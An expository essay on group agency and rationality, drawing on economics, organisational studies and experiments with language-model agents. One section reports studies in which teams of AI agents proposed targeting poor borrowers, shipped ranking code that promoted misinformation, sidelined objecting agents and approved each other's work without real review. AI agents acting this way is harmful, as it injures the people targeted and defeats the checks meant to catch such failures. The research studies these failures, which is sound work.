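A state counts as an agent for much the same reasons as a firm. Scholars often model the Cold War as a game between two rational players, the United States and the Soviet Union, which would make little sense if neither country could settle on a policy and carry it out. But ministries sometimes pursue conflicting policies for years, so the term fits a state less well than a small company.

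List's example of a collection that is not a group agent is the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at a given moment. Cooperation alone doesn't make a collection a group agent. When workers strike, or villagers work together to provide something they all need, List still locates the agency in the individuals, even if they share an intention. A trade union is different because it has officers and rules and can commit itself to a position that many members dislike. A crowd can become a group agent in the same way, for instance if protesters elect a committee to decide where to march and the others follow its decisions.

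The market is the hardest to classify of the cases that fail to qualify as agents, because it seems to correct its own inconsistencies. If coffee costs €9 in one town and €11 in the next, traders will buy in the first and sell in the second until the gap closes. But each trader does this for profit, and none of them aims to close the gap. An analyst can predict how the price will respond to a new tax by working out each seller's best reply, and treating the market as an agent with its own wants adds nothing to that calculation.

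Opinion polls may show that most people born in the 1990s want lower taxes, more public spending and a balanced budget. As with the wholesaler's board, a different majority can support each view without any single person being inconsistent, but people born in the 1990s never have to make a joint decision as a group. If a state's voters give the same answers, its finance ministry has to leave at least one of these demands unmet by the end of the financial year.

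### Organisations made of AI agents

None of these tests requires the members to be human. Emergent agency, one of Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors, can involve new abilities or new goals at the level of the group. For example, one program might find weaknesses in computer systems, another write code and a third send convincing emails, and together they could carry out an attack that none of them could manage alone. New goals are harder to establish, but they could arise as in the example of the board with three conditions, where an observer would see a company working to build a warehouse that no director wants.

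Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether well-behaved AI agents form a well-behaved organisation. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of agents running the same model. The agents in a team had different roles, communicated with each other and worked towards a common goal. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. The researchers also compared teams with hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat and randomly connected structures.

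In ten of the tasks, the team was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based each scenario on a case that a US federal agency brought against real offenders. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months and mentions that its most profitable borrowers include poorer households and some minority communities, who often extend their loans and pay late fees. In the printed example, a single agent refused to target vulnerable people and suggested fairer products instead, while the consultancy of agents proposed seeking out customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping documents ready to defend the practice to regulators.

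Several language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics grade measured how well the proposal fitted Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the organisation, nearly half the scale. The organisation scored higher on business value.

Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets the highest ethics score. When Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. They also asked human crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The raters judged what would happen if a company followed the proposal, so cautious wording alone did not raise the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations 0.38 on average and the single agents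 0.72. The language models had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so the gap in the human ratings was somewhat smaller but still clear. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unknown how closely another rater would have agreed.

The other two tasks were to write software, which the researchers could run, so no grader had to interpret the results. One program chose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on a limited budget. The other recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. In one run of the news task, a single agent's program filled 20% of its top 50 places with misinformation, while a team's program filled 88%. One agent on the team had promised in the documentation to keep misinformation low, but another had written ranking code that moved an article up the list when it looked more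 like misinformation.

From the records of what the agents wrote to each other, Shen and colleagues identify two mechanisms behind the gap:

- **Splitting up the task.** A manager agent divides the work, and each of the others reasons about its own piece. An agent that only prepares financial projections doesn't ask whether the loans are fair, and any constraint that the manager leaves out of the instructions tends to disappear. Single agents had the whole problem before them and always considered the ethics explicitly.
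- **Failed correction.** Some agents in the consultancy did object. Their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that put the final proposal together heard mostly from those who had gone along. In the software team, agents had to approve one another's work, and they tended to run the existing tests and approve it.

The news program also shows how the board's problem can go unsolved. The team had two incompatible judgements about misinformation, one in its documentation and one in its code, and nobody reconciled them. By Pettit's tests, the team is therefore a poor example of a group agent. It could still do harm, and anyone predicting its behaviour should have read the code. It is doubtful that the team had acquired a *goal* of spreading misinformation, because a blunder that nobody caught explains the ranking equally well. Shen and colleagues accept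 that failures of competence can lead to failures of this kind.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished in the sepsis task and in the consultancy, where it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the news task, both the single agent and the team improved, but the gap stayed at 0.14. The GPT models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often couldn't send a correctly formatted email, so its teams did poorly at business too. Changing who reported to whom mattered much less than the model, with only small effects on either score across 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents.

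Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that, in some realistic cases, good behaviour by a single agent does not carry over to an organisation of the same agents. They acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of work, that enforcement actions are a rough guide to what is wrong, and that crowdworkers are not ethicists. They also don't know whether OpenAI trained its models on the published rules that the study used to grade them. All five models date from 2025. The improvement in Claude Opus 4.5 may mean that later models have closed more of the gap, but the news task is a reason to test whole teams before assuming so.

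### Reliable organisations from unreliable members

Human institutions don't need everyone in them to be good. For example, a company has one person order goods and another pay for them, and brings in outside auditors. Waites (2026) argues in *Artificial Organisations* that designers of AI systems should also seek reliability through structure, even when they can't trust each agent.

Waites built a system for writing documents to try this out. An agent called the Composer drafts the text, which must then satisfy two checkers. The Corroborator can see all the sources and checks whether they support the draft's claims. The Critic judges whether the draft is coherent and complete, as a reader would, without seeing the sources. It has no means of opening them, whatever its instructions are, whereas banks that forbid their advisers to share secrets with their traders must rely on the staff to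 obey.

Across 474 small writing projects, the Corroborator classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as containing fabrication. The system completed 69% of the projects, after an average of 4.3 rounds of revision, and quality scores rose by 79% between first submission and final acceptance. In one project, Waites gave the system an impossible task, a literature review based only on raw search records. The system first made things up, then over five rounds moved towards refusing and proposing alternatives, although no agent had instructions to refuse.

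This is weaker evidence than Shen and colleagues offer, as Waites largely acknowledges. Waites observed a working system and ran no controlled comparison, and every result comes from one family of models. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. The rise in quality scores is partly a result of the acceptance rule, because a draft that didn't improve enough would not have been accepted, and the 52% figure comes from the Corroborator's own assessment.

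The two studies examined different kinds of checking, which may be why their findings seem to conflict. In the consultancy, an objector could only send emails, which the others were free to ignore, whereas Waites's Corroborator can stop a draft. But the power to block is not enough by itself, because the software agents could also reject each other's work and rarely did. Unlike them, the Corroborator has no task except checking, and it has something definite to check against. Shen and colleagues report that simply adding reviewers did not close the gap.

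When agents divide a task, what gets lost may matter as much as who checks the work. Waites retells a parable by the economist Herbert Simon about two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. One assembles a thousand parts in a single sequence and has to start again after every interruption. The other builds stable units of ten parts and then joins them, so he loses little work each time. Simon estimated that the second watchmaker is about 4,000 times faster. The method works because most of the connections in a watch are between parts of the same unit. But a rule against exploiting poor borrowers applies to the loan plan as a whole, so an agent that sees only the revenue forecast, or only the marketing, may find nothing in its own part that breaks the rule.

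### How far the analogy with human organisations goes

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls collections of AI agents a "partial organizational analogue". Liu finds five similarities with human organisations. The agents divide work into roles, coordinate tasks that depend on each other, and repeat routines. They also pass work across boundaries, for example to a human reviewer, and produce results that no single agent produced.

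Contracts, reputations, loyalties and professional standards hold an organisation of human employees together. An AI reviewer reviews because a prompt assigns it that role and the software gives it the draft, and designers can copy or reset it with almost no social consequences. Colleagues also share a history and can fill in what a memo leaves out, while AI agents depend on what somebody has written down, stored and passed on. Liu uses the term *contextual transaction cost* for the burden of keeping information usable between agents, which includes extra computing, information lost in summaries, gradual changes in meaning and the work of checking.

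Liu concludes that copying human organisation charts is often a mistake. In a simulation of 8,000 office tasks, a committee of debating agents was 24 percentage points less likely to succeed than a single agent, and a hierarchy under a manager was 12 points less likely. Agents that worked through a shared, structured memory were 19 points more likely to succeed. Liu decided what would help or hinder the agents in the model, so the results show what follows from the theory but don't confirm it.

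The tests with real language models were small and did not include committees or hierarchies. On tasks such as software repair and legal review, a single commercial model succeeded in all 12 runs. A pipeline of agents that planned, solved, reviewed and combined their work succeeded in 10 of 12. Agents with a shared memory also succeeded every time and did slightly better work, but needed about ten times as much coordination. The tasks were evidently too easy to show what a team might add.

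The way these systems work gives Liu's point about errors more general support. Three human directors usually bring different experience to a vote, but three copies of one model with the same instructions and documents share its flaws, so their agreement is worth little more than one opinion. A board of copies would seldom face the discursive dilemma, which requires disagreement, but it would also seldom catch its own errors. Liu recommends using different models, tools and sources of evidence.

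Part of the contrast with human organisations looks overstated. Liu writes that AI agents do not form informal coalitions, but in the consultancy run by Shen and colleagues, agents dropped the objectors from their emails and carried on with those who cooperated. Outwardly, this is how an office faction behaves, though the agents may have done it only because the objectors contributed nothing to their assigned tasks. Either way, the objections never reach the person who receives the proposal.

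The difference in motives matters more after colleagues have cut an analyst out of a project. A human analyst might resign or report the bank to a regulator, out of conscience or for fear of losing a professional licence. An AI agent has no licence to lose, so if its designers want an ignored objection to reach a human, they have to give the agent a way to send it and instructions about when to do so.

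## What it means for an agent to act irrationally

An agent acts irrationally when it chooses an action that, given its beliefs, serves its goals less well than another action available to it. An agent can act rationally without having admirable goals, true beliefs or a good result. For example, a shopkeeper who insures the shop against fire acts rationally even if the shop never burns down.

This makes irrationality hard to recognise from outside. Suppose the online coffee seller cuts its price to €5 a bag, €1 less than it pays the wholesaler, and loses €100 a day on 100 bags. The owner may want the whole town's custom even at a loss, or may want to ruin the shopkeeper. The software may be using an old price list on which beans cost €4, or may be too crude to account for costs. Or the owner may know that the price is a mistake and keep it only because so much money has already been lost.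 Only the last explanation makes the owner irrational. The explanations also call for different remedies, since a new price list would not stop an owner who wants to ruin the shopkeeper.

### Unusual goals, malice, false information and lack of skill

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. As Teo (2026) points out in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, people often refuse offers below about 30% of the total, even though accepting would leave them with more money. Refusing is irrational if the player wants only money, but it may be the best choice if the player also cares about fair treatment.

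An observer who can invent a new goal for every action can call any action rational. Checking for consistency across many choices partly prevents this. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink. No stable ranking of drinks can explain those preferences. Most people do fairly well by this standard. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), only 13% of experimental subjects made no inconsistent choices, but most of the others came close to full consistency.

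An agent can rationally pursue malice, the goal of harming somebody. Suppose a dismissed employee deletes the company's customer records, knowing that the police will trace it. If revenge matters more to the employee than avoiding prison, the act is rational, and a longer sentence may not prevent it. If the employee acts in a rage and is horrified an hour later, the act is irrational because it defeated goals that the employee held before and after. The company can't tell which happened from the empty database alone. A one-day delay on large deletions might stop the enraged employee, but the vengeful one would wait and delete the records anyway.

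False information excuses an agent from a charge of irrationality only if the agent looked for information sensibly. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had ten AI agents answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. Claude Opus 5 lost no accuracy, but the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 43.5 percentage points, and its searches turned up evidence against the suggestion 55.5 points less often. Luna's answers may have been reasonable given what it had found, but it had chosen the searches. The accuracy of GLM-5, a Chinese model, fell by 21.2 points although contrary evidence appeared in its search results as often as before, so the fault lay in which documents it opened or what it concluded.

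An agent can also fail because it can't work out the best action. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that recognised well-known games by name. Given only an anonymous table of payoffs, it solved 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Its success with the named games came largely from memory. Such a failure is no more irrational than a beginner's loss at chess. The agent would be acting irrationally if it knew that it couldn't solve such games and still staked its owner's money on its answers.

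### Errors, biases and rules

Random error has no consistent direction. A shopkeeper who guesses tomorrow's demand carelessly will order too much on some days and too little on others, and over a year the mistakes largely cancel out. But they cancel only on average, so one wrong dose of a drug can still kill a patient even if all the other doses are accurate.

A systematic bias pushes choices in the same direction each time. An optimistic shopkeeper orders too much nearly every week, and a supplier who notices can take advantage of it.

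Rule-following means applying a fixed procedure without comparing the alternatives. It can look rational until circumstances change. A shopkeeper who always adds 50% to the wholesale price will charge €9 when beans cost €6 wholesale, which happens to be the best reply in the coffee market. If the wholesale price rises to €8.50, the same rule gives €12.75, and every customer buys online.

Following a rule can also be sensible because working out the best action takes effort. Herbert Simon made this the basis of bounded rationality, the pursuit of goals with limited information, time and computing power. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to economists' assumption that people know every option and can rank all the consequences. Simon's more realistic agent decides what would be good enough, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that qualifies. If nothing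 qualifies for a long time, the agent lowers the standard. Simon later called this way of choosing *satisficing*.

A shopkeeper phoning suppliers for beans under €6.20 might accept the third one's offer of €6.10 and never learn that the ninth would have charged €5.90. To calculate the ideal number of calls, the shopkeeper would have to know roughly what the remaining suppliers charge, which is part of what the calls are meant to find out. This makes it hard to argue that the shopkeeper is still optimising once the time and effort of phoning are included.

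### Logit response: noisy choice

Logit response is a mathematical model of an agent that usually, but not always, picks the better action. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × expected payoff), so for an action a with expected payoff u(a),

P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ exp(β × u(b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. The number β measures how strongly payoffs guide the choice. With two actions that pay 1 and 0, the probability of the better one is exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1):

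| β | Calculation | Better action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% |
| 1 | 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) | 73% |
| 5 | 148.4 / (148.4 + 1) | 99% |

At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best reply. The more a mistake reduces the agent's payoff, the less often the agent makes it. For example, the shopkeeper in the original coffee market might have β = 1, with profits measured in hundreds of euros. If the online seller charges €10, charging €9 earns the shopkeeper 3 instead of 2, and the shopkeeper does so 73% of the time. If the online seller charges €9, matching that price earns 1.5 instead of 0, and the shopkeeper matches it 82% of the time. The value of β depends on the units of the payoffs, so an analyst can't compare a β estimated in euros with one estimated in points.

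Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that a language model picks each piece of text using exactly this formula. The model's scores for the candidates replace the payoffs, and β is the inverse of the temperature setting. The scores come from training and need not match what the model's user would gain, so this doesn't make the model a noisy profit-maximiser.

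Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments with a one-letter answer. The models reliably preferred an investment that was better on both return and risk, and their rankings were rarely circular. However, adding a clearly inferior third investment shifted the odds between the other two. If each investment's score reflected only its own merits, those odds would depend only on the difference between the two scores. When two investments were identical, most models also strongly favoured one position on the list. The study tested only instant answers, and a model that reasons at length before answering might do better.

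### Level-k reasoning: limited thought about others

In level-k reasoning, an agent calculates correctly but underestimates how much the others are thinking. The standard illustration is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

| Level | What the player expects | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing; picks at random | 50 on average |
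| 1 | everyone else is at level 0 | ⅔ × 50 = 33.3 |
| 2 | everyone else is at level 1 | ⅔ × 33.3 = 22.2 |
| 3 | everyone else is at level 2 | ⅔ × 22.2 = 14.8 |

At level k the guess is 50 × (⅔)ᵏ, which shrinks towards 0. If everyone guesses 0, nobody can do better by changing their guess, and this is the game's only equilibrium. But people don't start at 0. Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that the average first guess in the economist Rosemarie Nagel's original experiment was 36.7. Two-thirds of that is about 24.5, so a guess of 22 would have beaten a guess of 0. Guessing 0 is a best reply only for someone who expects the others to guess 0 too.

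From level 1 upwards, each player chooses a best reply to a belief, so the choice is rational by the definition above. The player's mistake is to believe that everybody else thinks exactly one step less. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) also describes a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, in which players expect a mixture of all lower levels. A level-2 player who expects equal numbers of players at levels 0 and 1 predicts an average guess of 41.7 and guesses 27.8.

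In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tried to separate wrong beliefs from wrong calculations. They gave four language models four games in which each level of reasoning from 1 to 10 has its own correct action. When the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the correct action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, usually because it reasoned correctly but stopped one step early. When the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves, accuracy in one bargaining game fell below 3%.

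Some of these apparent failures may have been good play. In one game, each player asks for an amount between 50 and 70 and receives it, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent. A level-9 opponent aims for 52, so Zhang and Sarkar counted 50 as the correct reply. In 64 of 80 trials, the models asked for 70 instead, although they had identified the opponent's level almost perfectly. But Zhang and Sarkar generated the opponent's past moves with a logit rule, which adds noise. Even at their lowest noise setting, the rule produces 52 only about three-quarters of the time. Asking for 50 then brings about 68 on average (50 + 0.76 × 24), while asking for 70 brings a certain 70. The models may have detected this noise, which the scoring ignores.

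### How people depart from rationality

Psychologists have reported dozens of biases, some of which other researchers could not reproduce. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychology experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Three of the effects that held up are relevant here:

- Anchoring is the pull of a number that people have just seen. People who read that New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco gave lower estimates of the distance than people who read that it is less than 6,000 miles.
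- Framing is a change in choice caused by wording alone. People prefer a safe medical programme when they read how many patients it will save, and a gamble when they read how many will die.
- The sunk-cost effect is the influence of money that is already gone. People say they are more likely to sit through a football match in freezing weather if they paid for the ticket. This effect was weaker than the other two.

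The planning fallacy may matter more for risk analysis than any of these. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) defines it as underestimating the time, cost and risks of future actions while overestimating their benefits. In a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but they took more than 55.

These results are all averages, so a given person may not show every bias. But because the errors go in a consistent direction, an analyst can correct for them, for instance by adding time to a contractor's estimate.

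### How organisations depart from rationality

The inconsistent majorities on the wholesaler's board are one reason to doubt List's suggestion that profit-maximising firms may be more rational than people, and research on how organisations make decisions gives others.

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison used three models to explain the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The rational-actor model treats a government as a single agent that picks the best means to its ends. This explains fairly well why the Soviet Union might have wanted missiles in Cuba, but not why Soviet crews left the secret missile sites without camouflage, where American spy planes could photograph them. In the organisational-process model, the crews did so because they built the sites as they built them at home, where nobody had needed to hide them. The governmental-politics model treats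 a decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests and influence. The American blockade of Cuba emerged from days of argument among advisers, some of whom wanted air strikes, and it may not have been anyone's first choice at the start.

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Simon's colleagues Richard Cyert and James March, describes pricing routines in a department store. Buyers divided the wholesale cost by 0.6 and moved to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $6 sold for $9.95. A simple model built on such rules predicted 188 of 197 prices to the cent, without any estimate of what customers would pay. Cyert and March also found that firms look for a new approach mainly when something has gone wrong, and look first for solutions close to the old one. An outsider who can predict such a firm very well in normal times will predict it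 badly in a crisis.

A routine can also make danger look normal. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing seven people, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers and managers accepted a little more damage each time a shuttle returned safely, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers.

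Vaughan argues that the managers largely followed NASA's rules, which demanded firm numbers before anyone changed an accepted judgement. Many people had concluded instead that the managers knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. If Vaughan is right, an investigator who looked only for malice or rule-breaking would have missed the main cause. The organisation could act against its own goal of bringing the crew home without any one person being irrational.

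### How AI agents depart from rationality

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues compared how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (February 2026). In an earlier experiment, 411 people had played 300-round games against 15 simple programs, each with a pattern that a player could exploit. The researchers gave the same task to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B. Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, apparently because they found the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B did worse than the other models, and its win rate fell as the game went on.

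The researchers then used an AI system to write short programs that predicted each player's next move. The simplest good program for people counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. For the Gemini models, it also tracks which move tends to follow which. The programs for people and both Gemini models include a tendency to repeat the previous choice, so the stronger players were not free of bias. However, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a program can predict a player's behaviour without reflecting how the player decides.

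*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, which Teo published in May, contains no new experiment. It collects fifteen earlier comparisons and offers a theory to explain them:

y_human = y_strategic + δ, and y_LLM = y_strategic

Here y is the agent's choice, y_strategic is the textbook solution, and δ is the effect of bounded rationality. Teo argues that language models have read the solutions to famous games and so reproduce those solutions without the mental limits that produce δ in people. In unfamiliar games, models should make different errors from people, which fits the poor results Nie and colleagues found with anonymous payoff tables.

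For famous games, however, some of the paper's evidence points the other way. The prisoner's dilemma, perhaps the most famous game, has the same structure as one day in the coffee market, so the textbook solution for a single round is not to cooperate. One of the collected studies found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, against 37% for people, so the model was further from the textbook solution than people were.

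Teo's June paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model family, and compared them with published human results. In a public goods game, four players each received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing gave the group more tokens but left the contributor with fewer. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, and the largest model almost always kept contributing even when the instructions pointed out the final round.

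In the two-thirds game, larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest guessed 44.4 at every temperature, further from the equilibrium than the average person's guess. That number is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have reasoned two steps from 100 instead of one step or less from 50. The level an analyst assigns to a player therefore depends on the assumed starting point. Teo concludes that the models recall a fixed level for each type of game and don't revise it during play.

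All three papers find that language models are poor substitutes for people, partly because people differ from one another more than repeated runs of a model do. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that general-purpose models tend to underestimate the variety of human responses.

Wang and colleagues saw models adapt rapidly during a game, while Teo saw no adaptation in the June experiments. The games differed, but the age and size of Teo's models probably explain much of the disagreement. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and never in the last, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, compared with 10%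 to 20% for people.

Cooperating in the last round is a mistake if only points matter. But if training has given Claude something like a goal of dealing fairly, cooperating serves that goal, as refusing an offer can in the ultimatum game. Affonso also allows that the model may not reason backwards from the last round.

Tests of individual biases also give mixed results. People who read a description of a woman may judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a comparison in which people made this type of error in 58.5% of judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8%. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models business decisions designed to trigger six human biases. Anchoring affected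 the models as it affects people. Framing moved their choices in the opposite direction from people's, which is still a bias because the wording should make no difference. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases, though the test used only five decisions for each bias.

Whether an agent seems to be influenced by sunk costs can depend on the test. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), mentioning past spending had no effect on GPT OSS 120B's written decisions, while it shifts people's by about 35 percentage points. But when Xiao and Yu gave search agents a record of ten fruitless steps, most of the agents changed strategy less often than after an equally long neutral record. The difference was 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next. Describing the work as the agent's own rather than somebody else's made no detectable difference, so the agents apparently weren't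 persisting to justify their own investment.

These results do not support classifying software as rational and people as irrational. The better language models find patterns faster than people and avoid some human errors, but the order of a list or a useless extra option can change their choices. Much other software, like the textbook sellers' pricing programs, only follows rules. People have well-documented biases, but most make nearly consistent choices, and their modest guesses in the two-thirds game are closer to winning than the equilibrium guess.

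Human biases also change slowly, whereas a software update can change an AI agent's behaviour overnight. Affonso found that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. A company that made this switch in its negotiating agent, without changing the instructions, could find that the agent almost never cooperated.

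## How mixing rational and irrational agents changes the outcome

A few irrational agents can move a whole population away from the outcome that rational agents would reach, though in other settings a few rational agents can move a mostly irrational population back towards it. The outcome depends largely on how the rational agents respond to the others' mistakes.

### Complements and substitutes

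Actions are strategic complements if an agent has reason to do more of something when others do more of it. For example, if coffee costs €8.50 a bag wholesale, a seller does best to charge €10 when a rival charges €10, and €9 when the rival charges €9. Actions are strategic substitutes if an agent has reason to do less when others do more. If neighbouring farmers plant more coffee, a farmer can expect a lower price for beans and does better to plant less.

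*Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1985) models populations in which some agents predict the others' behaviour well and some predict it badly. When actions are strategic substitutes, meaning each agent does less of something as others do more of it, even a few good predictors bring the population to equilibrium much faster. When actions are strategic complements, meaning each agent does more as others do more, good predictors make little difference and bad predictors have a disproportionate effect on the result, as the same economists concluded in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989).

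Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that many agents each choose a number, and that all of them would choose 0 if everyone were rational. A quarter of them choose 1 whatever happens. The rest know this, and their best reply is b times the population average, A. Then

A = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × b × A, so A = 0.25 / (1 − 0.75b)

| | b | Each rational agent chooses | Population average |
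|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| No interaction | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Substitutes | −0.8 | −0.125 | about 0.16 |

With b = 0.8, rational agents contribute 0.375 of the 0.625 departure from 0, because their best reply is to move part of the way towards the stubborn quarter. With b = −0.8, they move in the opposite direction and cancel part of the error. The two cases differ by a larger factor when the stubborn minority is smaller. If only 5% of agents are stubborn, the average is about 0.21 under complements (b = 0.8) and 0.03 under substitutes (b = −0.8).

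The setting can also change how many agents make mistakes. In the table, the stubborn agents are 0.5 away from their best reply under complements and 1.125 away under substitutes. If losses grow with the square of that distance, stubborn agents lose about five times as much under substitutes. Agents who make mistakes less often when the losses are larger, as in the logit model, will therefore make fewer mistakes under substitutes. *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) makes this argument and reviews experiments that support it.

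### Experiments with prices

Fehr and Tyran's own experiments concern money illusion, in which people confuse a sum of money with what it can buy. In an earlier survey, respondents read about two graduates who started on the same salary. Ann got a 2% rise when there was no inflation, and Barbara got a 5% rise when inflation was 4%. Ann was better off, but 64% of respondents thought Barbara would be happier.

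In the main experiment, participants played firms in groups of four. In each period, every player chose a price from 1 to 30, and their earnings depended on that price and the average price of the other three. The prices were complements. A printed table gave the earnings for each combination, so a player who had guessed the others' average only had to find the largest number in a column. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two-thirds and handed out new tables. Everyone knew all the tables. The cut lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6 but left every player's real earnings in equilibrium unchanged. One type of player, for example, went from 600 points to 200, which were worth just as much because prices were a third as high.

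Some groups had tables in points, and others had tables corrected for the price level. Prices fell to the new equilibrium fairly quickly with the corrected tables. They took a long time with the tables in points, and players earned roughly half of what they otherwise would have during the adjustment.

Fehr and Tyran then replaced three of the four players with computers that always chose the best reply. The remaining player knew this and knew how the computers would respond to each price. Prices now fell quickly with either kind of table, so few players can have been badly confused themselves. They had apparently kept their prices up because they expected *others* to be confused, which was a good reason to do so under complements. The groups with corrected tables also consisted of four people and adjusted without much trouble, which rules out the simpler explanation that people are just slow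 to adjust when they are unsure about other people.

These groups reached the equilibrium in the end. A later version of the game had two stable equilibria, one with low prices and high real earnings and the other with high prices and earnings that were high only in points. Groups whose earnings tables were in points drifted to the worse equilibrium. Several players tried to lead their group out of it by charging very little for a few periods, but this cut their own earnings sharply and they gave up. Against rational computers, almost everyone eventually learned to play the better equilibrium.

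Another experiment compared complements with substitutes directly, keeping the real earnings the same. Fehr and Tyran first calculated how many periods a group should need to reach the new equilibrium. An adaptive player in these calculations expects the last period's average price to continue:

| Players in the group | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| four adaptive | 12 periods | 12 periods |
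| three adaptive, one rational | 11 periods | 2 periods |

When prices are strategic complements, one rational player shortens the adjustment to the new equilibrium by only one period, because that player's best reply is to price close to the other three. When prices are strategic substitutes, the rational player prices below the new equilibrium and lowers the average, so in the next period the adaptive players expect a price near the equilibrium level.

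Real groups adjusted much faster under substitutes, as predicted. They reached the new equilibrium almost at once, which was faster than the calculation predicted. About 70% of players went straight to the new equilibrium price, although the calculation predicted that nobody would in a group of three adaptive players and one rational player. About twice as many players as under complements expected the new equilibrium in the first period after the change. The same kind of people formed better expectations when bad ones cost them more, so the share of adaptive players is not fixed by nature, and an analyst can't measure the share of irrational agents in one setting and assume it in another.

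### When rational traders can correct a market

Fehr and Tyran doubt the argument, often made by economists, that competition makes individual irrationality harmless because rational traders earn more and drive the others out. Competition doesn't drive consumers out of the market for choosing inconsistently, and irrational investors who take bigger risks may earn more on average and survive.

A better argument comes from markets in which the traders have no intelligence. In a double auction, buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices until a bid and an asking price match. Gode and Sunder (1993) filled such a market with programs that named prices at random but could not trade at a loss. Fehr and Tyran report that, under some conditions, these markets still allocate goods as competitive theory predicts. Much of this result comes from the rule against losses. If a buyer values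 a bag of coffee at €12 and it costs the seller €6, any price the rule allows benefits one or both of them and harms neither. A seller whose cost is €13 can't trade with this buyer at any price.

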